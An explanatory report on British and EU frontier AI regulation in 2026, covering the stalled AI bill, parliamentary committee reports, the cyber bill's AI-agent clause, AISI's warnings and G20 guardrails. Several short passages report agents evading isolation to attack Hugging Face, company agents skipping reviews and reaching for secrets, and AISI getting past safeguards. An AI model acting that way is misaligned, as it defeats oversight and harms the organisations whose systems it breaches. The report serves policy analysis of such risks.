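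A law would most likely require companies to let AISI test a frontier model before offering it in Britain. That would not have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer the model there. Similarly, the EU has a binding law on powerful AI models, yet its cyber security agency, ENISA, received only the older Mythos 5 in early September, according to The Next Web. The comparison is rough because ENISA does not enforce that law, but de Zoete's letter implies that no other EU body had the newer model either.

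Parliament could go further and require any developer with British customers to submit all its frontier models, including those it sells only abroad. Anthropic has a London office and revenue in Britain, so a regulator could enforce a fine against it. But Anthropic could not have obeyed such a law in June without breaking American export controls. Because its managers and most valuable assets are in the United States, it would almost certainly have followed the American rules and either paid the fine or left the British market.

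A law would have been more useful for the models of 22 September, assuming their developers wanted to sell them in Britain. If sharing models with AISI had been a condition of sale, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to share them or launch them later in Britain. They could also have told the White House that British law required them to share. As far as is publicly known, the White House had only made a request, so to stop them it would have had to issue a formal order against an ally. A company might still have delayed its British launch, which would have left customers waiting but kept an untested model off the British market.

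Britain would need the American government's agreement to get access to a model that stays in the United States. The committee that listed the ten weaknesses wants ministers to pass a law at home and to pursue cooperation on model access during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

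## The frontier AI bill announced in 2024 and not introduced

Labour once planned to create a legal power to obtain models, which AISI lacked in September 2026. The party's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as Computer Weekly reported. By early December 2026, ministers had neither introduced such a law nor published a draft.

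Peter Kyle, who became Technology Secretary after the election, had outlined the idea in opposition. In February 2024 he proposed a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. He also wanted companies to report any plan to train a model beyond certain capabilities, to test it under independent oversight and to meet tough information security standards.

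According to Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, Labour described its plan as putting companies' voluntary safety commitments on a statutory footing. But even if Parliament had made the Seoul commitments binding word for word, Anthropic could still have withheld Mythos 5.1. A law on testing would have had to build on the promise that four developers made at Bletchley.

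### The King's Speech of July 2024

A King's Speech opens each session of Parliament. The King reads it, but the government writes it to set out its plans for the session, as Freshfields' *King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains. The government also publishes background notes, which can include bills the speech leaves out.

In the Labour government's first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024, the King told Parliament that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation to place requirements on those working ...".

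This promise was weaker than it may appear. The official text, *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), gives the name of a bill in brackets after some promises, such as "Employment Rights Bill" after the passage on workers, but gives none after the sentence on AI. UKTN (2024) pointed out that the wording did not explicitly commit the government to introducing a bill, and Bird & Bird found nothing in the background notes about what the requirements would be. Harbottle & Lewis' *The King's Speech and the AI Bill* lists the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill among the measures in the same programme. That bill did have a name, and it had reached the House of Lords by autumn 2026.

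According to Euronews (2024), many people had expected a law similar to the EU AI Act. The EU law covers many uses of AI, including in recruitment and medical devices, while Labour's manifesto promised rules only for the developers of the most powerful models.

### What the narrow bill would have contained

Because no text is public, outsiders know about the bill only from ministers' remarks and press reports. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had planned a short bill within months of taking office. It would have required companies to hand over large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for AISI to test.

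No minister publicly set out a legal test for which companies or models the bill would cover. Judging by their position in the industry, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly have been among the "handful". The King's phrase "those working to develop" might also have covered a company that was still training its first large model and had nothing on sale, though the drafters might not have kept that wording.

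The reported duty to hand over models went further than Kyle's earlier plan for sharing test data. A company that shares its data has chosen the tests itself, whereas a company that hands over a model lets AISI choose them. The reports do not settle several practical questions:

- how long before a release AISI would have received the model
- whether AISI could have tested it with the safeguards switched off
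- whether every new version would have counted
- what penalty a company would have faced for refusing.

AISI would probably have received models before their release, since the voluntary agreements already aimed at this. There is much less reason to think it could have blocked a release, because a duty to submit a model for testing does not include that power and none of the reports described one.

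At a Financial Times conference in November 2024, Kyle said that the bill would make the existing testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which would receive public money and broad aims from ministers but manage its own work. An independent AISI might have found it easier to criticise a developer whose investment ministers wanted. But independence would not by itself have given it power over companies, and Kyle did not say at the conference who would appoint its leaders and set its budget.

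### Why the bill did not appear

At the same conference, Kyle said he expected to legislate within a year. By February 2025 the timetable was slipping, and in June The Guardian reported that he intended to replace the short bill with a "comprehensive" one in the next session of Parliament.

| Date | What happened | The government's explanation | Reported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The short bill slipped to the summer at the earliest | Ministers were still refining their proposals and would consult the public | Ministers wanted to align with Washington and feared putting off AI companies |
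| June 2025 | A wider bill replaced it, to follow in the next session | One bill would cover issues including safety and copyright | Ministers saw the bill as a way to settle the copyright dispute |
| May 2026 | The King's Speech contained no AI bill | None in the speech; ministers had argued earlier for relying on existing rules and staying adaptable | No firm account |

Unnamed Labour sources made the claim about Washington, and the government did not confirm it. The claim fits two decisions ministers made in February 2025, though Britain could have had its own reasons for both. Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and Kyle dropped bias from AISI's remit the same week.

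More public evidence supports the copyright explanation. In the first half of 2025, the two Houses of Parliament sent the Data (Use and Access) Bill back and forth, largely because of a dispute over AI companies' use of copyrighted work. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes how the dispute dominated the bill's final stages. Ministers got the bill through by promising to return to copyright, so they needed another bill that could cover it.

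Adding copyright to the bill probably made the safety measures harder to pass. The short bill would have affected a few developers, most of which had already agreed to testing. The wider one would also have affected musicians, authors, publishers and every company that trains a model on their work. The testing duty, which few people had opposed, would then have had to wait until ministers settled one of the most bitter arguments in British technology policy.

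Kyle moved to another department in September 2025, and ministers' answers became more general. In November 2025 Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords that AI "is already regulated in the UK" under a range of existing rules, according to Westminster Brief. In December Narayan described AISI's role as building an evidence base on the risks, according to Westminster Brief. He did not say it would be given legal powers.

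Growth was part of both the official and the reported explanations. In a debate in December 2025, Narayan told MPs that the government's approach to AI laws was to "balance growth and safety" and remain adaptable, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025). He also promoted an AI growth lab, where businesses would test products under modified regulations. The Guardian's sources had been blunter, describing a fear that rules would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

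### The King's Speech of May 2026

The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, included more than 30 bills, by Freshfields' count, but not the comprehensive AI bill. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* called AI legislation "conspicuously absent". The Society for Computers and Law's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) found measures affecting AI spread across other bills, including one on competition, but no single bill on AI.

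Ministers can introduce a bill that was left out of the King's Speech, and they sometimes do so in an emergency. But departments compete for parliamentary time and for the lawyers who draft legislation, and the speech shows which departments have succeeded. A bill that was left out needs strong backing from the Prime Minister.

Keir Starmer's government wrote the speech two months before Andy Burnham replaced him, so Burnham inherited a programme without an AI bill rather than choosing to leave one out. He could have added one but had not done so by early December. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham's 30 November announcement on AI and human control did not mention a frontier AI bill.

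### The human rights committee's report

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for an AI Act and a single statutory regulator. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals mainly with harms that are already happening. The committee heard about sexualised deepfakes, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

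The committee found the existing law "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no body coordinates their work. The committee also criticised the freedom of large developers to pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems. These organisations often have fewer resources and know less about the risks. For example, a council may be liable if a system it buys to assess benefit claims discriminates, even if the council cannot find out how the underlying model works.

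Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) write in *AI & Human Rights* that the proposed regulator would have had the power to test new systems before they reached the market and to withdraw risky ones. No report attributed this much power to Kyle's bill. The three lawyers also note the objections that an Act would take time to draft and that a single regulator might lack the specialist knowledge to oversee both hospitals and law firms.

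The government had two months to reply and missed the 14 November deadline. It responded later that month without committing to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for AISI, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. It said it would keep the current framework under review. This does not rule out a law, but a government about to introduce one would have had little reason to be so vague.

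### Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

The committee's chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, had introduced his own Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill six days before the report came out. It would ban developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in Britain. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can displace, subvert or get round the human authorities responsible, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The term usually means AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything.

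The campaign group ControlAI drafted the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would create powers to monitor and control "precursors", meaning resources or inputs that could contribute to building a superintelligence. It would also require the government to work towards an international ban.

The powers over precursors would probably have more practical effect than the ban. A developer may not know whether a system meets the definition until after building it, by which point a ban on development has already failed. Monitoring could begin earlier, but the government would have to decide which computing equipment, training methods or models to watch. Its list would need to cover the dangerous work without also regulating ordinary research.

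A British ban would also reach only part of the industry. It could stop Google DeepMind from doing the work in London but could not stop OpenAI in California. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) and Mondaq both describe a similar ban proposed in the United States by Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar. Supporters of a British ban accept its limited reach. A guest commentary published by RUSI argued for it as the first step towards a coalition of states, because no government has an interest in a technology nobody can control. But governments may want to get close to superintelligence for military or economic reasons even if none of them wants to lose control of it, and they may disagree about where the danger begins.

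Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government had left open the possibility of narrower measures on risks to national security.

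The bill had little chance without government support. It is a private member's bill, one introduced by an MP who is not a minister. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time. They can still put pressure on ministers, and Sobel wrote that his effort would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep".

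The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was listed for 13 November. No account of a debate or vote that day appears to have been published. On 19 November Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led a debate on regulating advanced AI, which *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. If that is right, MPs cannot have debated Sobel's bill six days earlier. Lake made the same claim before the debate, so it is weaker evidence than the official record would be. MPs most likely ran out of time before reaching the bill, which is common on the Fridays set aside for private members' bills.

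### The case for a statute

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the most detailed argument for a law in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The MPs argued that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide what risks society accepts. Developers currently make most of those decisions. According to the Society for Computers and Law, developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

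One answer to the committee is that ministers could set limits now without an Act, by publishing national risk thresholds and asking companies to adopt them. AISI has the expertise to help, and a public standard would make it harder for a company to defend weak thresholds of its own. But governments set themselves the goal of shared thresholds at Seoul, and companies went on writing their own.

The committee was also concerned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". At present, if AISI and a developer disagree, the developer's view prevails. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, with a regulator that could require independent checks, pause risky training and delay or prohibit a release.

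Such a regulator would often have to act on uncertain test results, and a mistaken delay could cost a company a great deal of money and keep useful software from hospitals. This is a good reason to give developers a quick right of appeal, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with them, since they face the same uncertainty and make money from the release.

Sobel and the Joint Committee on Human Rights make a different case, based on who can prevent harm. In the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), he called for protections covering the whole chain from developer to user, enforced by a single regulator. It makes sense to give duties to companies near the start of the chain because they know most about a model's weaknesses. However, a law covering police cameras, recruitment software and models that could help make weapons would take far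 longer to agree than a testing duty. The comprehensive bill of 2025 had the same problem.

Lake said that powerful systems were advancing "at a pace that regulation has failed to match", and he pointed to AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems. These incidents are good evidence that voluntary safeguards can fail, but weaker evidence for the narrow bill of 2024. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before there was a release for AISI to assess. A law that only required companies to submit models before release might not have prevented that attack, which is why the Business committee also wants rules on training and internal use.

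### The case against a statute

Ministers have pointed to AISI's early access to Anthropic's models as evidence that the voluntary approach works. Kyle also said in 2024 that the voluntary agreements were working, though he still wanted to make them binding.

Supporters of the voluntary approach can also argue that it gives AISI deeper access than a law would. A company under a legal duty has a reason to hand over only what the law requires and to have its lawyers check each request. For instance, a law requiring OpenAI to submit "a model" might not have covered the safeguard prototypes the company showed testers in 2025.

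A law can set a minimum without stopping companies from offering more. The Business committee proposed a regulator separate from AISI so that the institute's researchers could keep working with developers while another body enforced the rules. But the committee also wants AISI's technical evidence to inform the limits the regulator enforces, so the separation would be incomplete and developers might be more careful about what they show AISI. Ministers would have to weigh that against the present risk of getting no access at all, as happened with Mythos 5.1.

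Another objection, based on Narayan's call to remain adaptable, is that a law on AI would soon be out of date. The technology's recent history supports him, since a bill written in 2024 around models like those behind ChatGPT would have missed much of the danger from agents that act for days without supervision. Ludlam and colleagues add that developers keep updating AI products after release, so a one-off approval would soon mean little.

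The usual way to keep a law up to date is to put the powers in an Act and the technical details in rules that a regulator can change. The Business committee also wants a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use to trigger a new assessment. Letting a regulator change the rules would make updates easier, but it would give unelected officials considerable freedom to decide what companies must do. Parliament could limit that freedom by requiring ministers to bring major changes back for approval. Voluntary commitments also go out of date, and the Seoul text is from May 2024.

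The economic objection is that developers may avoid Britain. Ministers worried about this in early 2025, according to The Guardian's sources, and Ludlam and colleagues report similar fears in the technology industry that too much regulation could hold back innovation. A company could launch products late in Britain or move research jobs elsewhere. The risk would be greatest if British rules differed sharply from those the company already followed in larger markets.

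The Business committee responds that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust. It used OECD figures to estimate that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output and make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. These estimates do not measure how much of the gain depends on a safety law. The argument about trust is still plausible for small firms, which cannot test a frontier model themselves and have to rely on someone else's judgement.

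Developers' views also weaken the economic objection. Burnham told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that some people in the leading laboratories had been calling for intervention, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). A company may welcome international rules that bind its competitors and still oppose a purely British law. But it would struggle to justify leaving the country over a legal duty to let AISI test its models, which it already allows voluntarily.

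## What the government proposed in autumn 2026

While the frontier AI bill remained delayed, ministers pursued three other measures in autumn 2026. They amended a cyber security bill already in Parliament, gave AISI the job of proposing technical standards, and called for an agreement among G20 members. By early December, none of these measures had imposed a duty on companies for developing frontier models. The cyber bill came closest, through a clause on AI agents, but the scope of that clause is disputed.

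### Whom the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers

The bill updates 2018 regulations on the cyber security of essential services. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* lists healthcare, energy, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure among the services the bill is meant to protect. The bill also extends the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. According to 10 Downing Street, operators must report serious attacks within 24 hours, and those that do less than required face tougher fines. Technology providers may also have to tell customers about significant incidents, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

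These duties depend on the service a company runs. Building a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software doesn't bring a developer under the bill. A developer that ran a large data centre in Britain could have to protect the building's systems and report attacks on them, but so could a company that used its data centre to store photographs.

A developer could also come under the bill as a supplier. According to a UK government factsheet, regulators will be able to designate "critical suppliers" to essential and digital services, and those suppliers must then meet mandatory cyber requirements. As hospitals and energy companies come to rely on AI models, a regulator could plausibly designate a company that provides one. That company would have to keep its service to them secure, but cyber requirements would not normally cover whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

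### What MPs and peers wanted to add

Several parliamentarians tried to make the bill do more about AI. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, who later introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, proposed an emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises, and could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the proposal, but the government had not endorsed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

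ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. A British off switch would help against an attack running on computers in Britain but would do little about a model running in Texas. Mark Boost, who heads the British cloud company Civo, welcomed the proposal but pointed out that foreign technology companies can themselves cut off Britain's services. He has an interest in saying so, since Civo competes with them, but the American export controls of June had just shown that he was right about AI models.

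Lord Tarassenko tabled three amendments on statutory powers for AISI. They were the closest proposal during the bill's passage to the testing duty Labour had planned in 2024. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links them to the attack on Hugging Face in July, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged 70,000 messages and files unnoticed over several days. The amendments probably failed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models as a gap on 18 November, and the government's summary of the bill on 30 November mentions no new powers for AISI.

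Lord Birt wanted a single regulator, an Office for Cyber Resilience, that could recommend adding new sectors to the twelve the bill covers. The government rejected a single regulator, Mondaq reports. It proposed 64 amendments. Lord Holmes, who proposed another 48, said the government's changes would create a regime for high-risk vendors and could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing them. Ministers might one day use such a power to stop an AI developer from supplying a sensitive network. The developer would lose a customer but would not have to test anything.

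### The AI minister's speech of 12 October

In his speech at Imperial College London, Kanishka Narayan said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) lists the measures announced that day. The government would explore strengthening parts of the cyber bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI-related risks. It was also working with the NCSC and AISI on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and wanted to support "AI verification", the development of ways to check claims about AI systems. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* adds that ministers were looking at how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses.

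Narayan told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. The companies had promised almost the same thing at Seoul, and they would still decide for themselves what counted as adequate.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects society, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She told ITPro that even incident reporting, the most modest measure, might apply only to operators of essential services, whom she called the "victims".

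Suppose an AI agent escapes from a developer's test and breaks into a hospital's network. The hospital knows that someone got in and what stopped working, but it may not know that the intruder was an AI agent, which company was running it or why the test failed to contain it. The developer has the agent's logs. If only the hospital had to report, officials would learn promptly about the damage but very little about the cause. If the developer caught the agent just before it reached the hospital, there would be no victim to report the escape.

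### The clause on AI agents

On 19 October, a week after the speech, the government tabled an AI amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it was meant to help officials understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with a consultation and secondary legislation to follow. Secondary legislation means detailed rules that ministers make under powers in an Act, usually with less debate.

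Two commentators read the clause very differently. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require developers to test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. In her view, a developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier once an energy company or data centre used its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a much narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

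If Smith is right, this would be the first British power over frontier developers. The narrower reading fits later events better. When Chi Onwurah asked in the Commons for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her, according to Miller. The Business committee's report, published a month after the amendment, still listed independent verification and mandatory incident reporting as gaps in British safeguards. But both readings could prove partly true, because a loosely worded clause can support either modest or sweeping rules, and nobody will know which until ministers draft them.

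Smith complained that the clause had received very little scrutiny because the government introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments. She also warned about its cost, citing research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Her complaint about scrutiny is fair, but the figures support her argument less well because Britain had no frontier AI law to cause those delays. They may reflect data protection or online safety rules, or a company's decision to launch in its home market first.

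Miller, whose company HelmGuard works on AI agents, thinks the clause does too little. When HelmGuard began monitoring its own agents, it found that they had changed colleagues' code, skipped required reviews and brought in unapproved software. One tried to fetch secrets from a live system, but the company's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, where nobody would normally look. None of them caused an incident, so the bill would not require a company to report them.

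The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November. On 30 November, after a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, the government promised another amendment, which would require it to review whether the rules should cover government services. By that date the bill was close to becoming law.

### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

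AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November about the use of AI to build AI. Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, the next day. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*, which carries a Reuters report, gives the fullest account of the letter. The directors found that companies were increasingly using AI to develop their next models. They said this had brought "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better ones without human involvement, a lot closer in recent months.

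The directors said they believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They also wrote that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that there is no reliable evidence these will be adequate for much more capable systems.

The point about safety techniques is better supported than the forecast, because AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested for its Trends Report. The forecast is harder to check because it depends on how much research AI now does inside a few companies, and AISI learns about that largely from those companies. Developers have commercial reasons to describe their progress as fast, though it would be odd for them to invent a danger that invites regulation.

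Although this kind of uncertainty is sometimes a reason to wait before passing a law, it is a poor reason to delay collecting information. Requiring developers to tell AISI how far their models are carrying out research on new models would be a small burden on them and would give AISI better evidence for its next forecast. The government's announcement of 30 November did not include such a requirement.

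### The standards AISI is drafting

Narayan said on 12 October that AISI would publish an initial view that afternoon of the areas where the government wanted progress on technical standards. The details were still to come on 30 November, when 10 Downing Street said AISI would publish them "for discussion" before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. They will probably cover monitoring of AI systems, openness about risks and how developers manage them, since Burnham asked for them all that day.

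A technical standard sets out how to do something well. A standard on monitoring might specify which of an agent's actions a developer should record, how long to keep the records and who should read them. AISI has no power to make a company follow a standard, so any it publishes will be voluntary at first.

The standards could still improve on the Seoul commitments, which let each company choose its own thresholds and methods. If a standard said that developers should report a containment failure within three days, a journalist could see that a developer who took three weeks had not met it. Nobody could check a promise to share information "as appropriate" in that way. A precise standard is also easier than a general principle to turn into law or write into a government contract.

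How precise the standards become may depend on AISI's position. It needs developers' cooperation to get access to models, and it will want them to adopt the standards, so it has some reason to ask for practices they already follow. But AISI has also seen several developers' safeguards and monitoring from the inside, so it knows better than most outsiders what a careful company can manage.

### The four guardrails

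Burnham announced in September that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency and seek a single set of global principles and standards, according to Diena.lt's Lithuanian report *Andy Burnhamas*. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee which principles he wanted. He hopes G20 leaders will agree them as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027.

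| Guardrail | Closest promise at Seoul | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in | Assess risks across a model's life and keep them within thresholds | Human control becomes an aim in itself, whatever threshold a company sets |
| Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and quick to report incidents | Publish information, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | Incident reporting |
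| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and explain outsiders' role "if at all" | Outside checks are expected |
| AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept from bad actors | Help with the world's greatest challenges, and apply safeguards | Very little |

Incident reporting is the clearest addition to the Seoul commitments, which cover models that might prove dangerous but barely address what a company should do after one has attacked somebody. The third guardrail would also stop a company from satisfying the commitments by explaining that no outsider had been involved.

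The guardrails are weaker than the Seoul commitments in one important respect, because they include no promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Burnham's first guardrail is that people should be able to step in, but it does not specify when they must. The guardrails also do not mention government access to models before release, although Burnham had spoken in September of ensuring the "access" needed to prepare for risks. Independent experts might include AISI, or a developer might prefer to choose its own.

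The larger change from the Seoul commitments is that governments, not companies, would sign the compact. China is a G20 member, so the compact could apply to developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba that did not sign at Seoul. But G20 agreements are political statements, so a government that signs one still has to pass a law or persuade its companies to comply. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* described the second guardrail as "requiring" developers to be transparent and report incidents, but Downing Street's text does not use that word.

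Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries as well as companies. The Budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, though the announcement does not break down the sum.

### A cabinet committee on AI

Burnham, the Prime Minister, will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. It has no authority over companies, but it could settle disagreements inside the government. Since the break-up of DSIT, the Cabinet Office has been responsible for AISI, while the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport has been taking the cyber bill through Parliament. The business department has an interest too, and Narayan's October speech appears under its name as well as the Cabinet Office's. If Burnham chooses, the committee can also settle the disagreement over rules that Breese reported.

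### The gathering at Buckingham Palace

On 4 December representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic went to Buckingham Palace for the publication of the ten Dumfries House Principles. According to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (Associated Press via ABC News, 2026), the principles state that AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and that humans must always be in control of it. They also mention "potential existential risks" and work that contributes to human dignity.

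The statement about human control closely matches the core principle Burnham had announced four days earlier, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. Having the leading developers on record as accepting it is useful, but the principles are not binding, and the King can bring executives together but cannot hold them to what they sign. The ABC News report mentions no deadline, reporting duty or outside check. The companies promised more on those points in the Seoul commitments, despite the qualifiers in that text.

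### Should Britain wait for international rules?

Narayan argued in October that no country can deal with the risks alone, because developers increasingly distribute capable models openly and so "make it impossible to be an isolated island". The argument is hard to rebut for open-weight models, because a British regulator could not withdraw them after a foreign developer had released them. An international agreement might also reassure developers worried that their rivals would not face the same limits, as Anthropic was when it dropped its promise to pause.

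He also said that much of the technology Britain will depend on comes from abroad, and that if the state cannot exercise meaningful control over it, "neither can the people that it represents". Ministers could use this to argue for international rules, because Parliament cannot control what an American company does in California. The same point is at least as good an argument for Parliament to use its power over what companies sell in Britain.

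The plan also needs the support of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The Associated Press reported that Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The G20 works by consensus, so his government could block the compact or insist on a text too vague to matter. The United States does cooperate with Britain on narrower questions, and in September Burnham announced a partnership between the two countries to use AI to defend critical infrastructure. An agreement on reporting serious cyber incidents may therefore be easier to reach than one on human control.

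Critics of the plan generally object to the further delay in domestic law, not to international rules. The Business committee gave a chapter of its report to Britain's international leadership, which it called a "window of opportunity". Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* says difficult questions about regulation "cannot be put off forever", and notes that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a dedicated AI bill immediately. If ministers waited for the Manchester summit before drafting a bill, more than three years would have passed since the King's Speech of July 2024.

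The NCSC has said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to Head Topics, he accepted that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

Many of the ten gaps listed by the Business committee would remain even if the summit went well. Two of them, independent verification and mandatory incident reporting, correspond closely to Burnham's guardrails. The guardrails do not include a power to stop a dangerous model, compensation for people it harms, or protection for employees who report concerns.

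Ministers could begin with those two while they negotiate the rest. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed principles for AI legislation that included testing, auditing and independent evaluators, IBTimes UK reported, so Anthropic, at least, would find it awkward to object. Drafting such a law would be useful even if the compact succeeds, because Britain would need one to make its own developers and suppliers comply.

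## The EU Code of Practice beside British expectations

While British ministers seek an agreement among G20 governments, the European Union already has a law on general-purpose AI models, the AI Act. The EU Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with it. The Code largely overlaps with the Seoul commitments but adds deadlines and a regulator that receives the results.

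### A voluntary code and the law beneath it

Article 53 of the Act applies to almost every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These providers must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cyber security.

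The Code explains how to carry out these duties. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters cover Article 53, and its Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55. Companies that sign can follow the Code to show that they comply to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the duties. Other companies have the same legal duties but must show compliance in some other way.

Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*.

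No such law backs the Seoul commitments, so a company that never signed them has made no promise to Britain. A company that refuses to sign the EU Code still has duties under EU law.

### Which models and companies are covered

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train it. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to danger, but a developer can estimate it before training ends. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

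Britain has no numerical threshold and no duty to notify. The Seoul signatories apply their commitments to their own frontier models, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses which systems it asks to test. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones.

On 9 September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies, such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, which the Safety and Security chapter may never affect because it applies only to models with systemic risk. The list has shrunk since 1 August 2025, when Euronews reported 26 early signatories, and the Commission does not explain why on its page. A separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content has more than 180 signatories.

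xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, and it was still missing from the list in September 2026. Counting xAI, nine of the 20 Seoul signatories appear on the list. None of the three Chinese ones does.

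The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, which put some pressure on companies to sign, but Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could decline.

### The safety framework

A signatory must write a safety framework and approve it internally at least two weeks before releasing a model in the EU, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The framework sets out the company's risk limits, its planned safeguards and who is responsible for them. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far, which a government could use to prepare.

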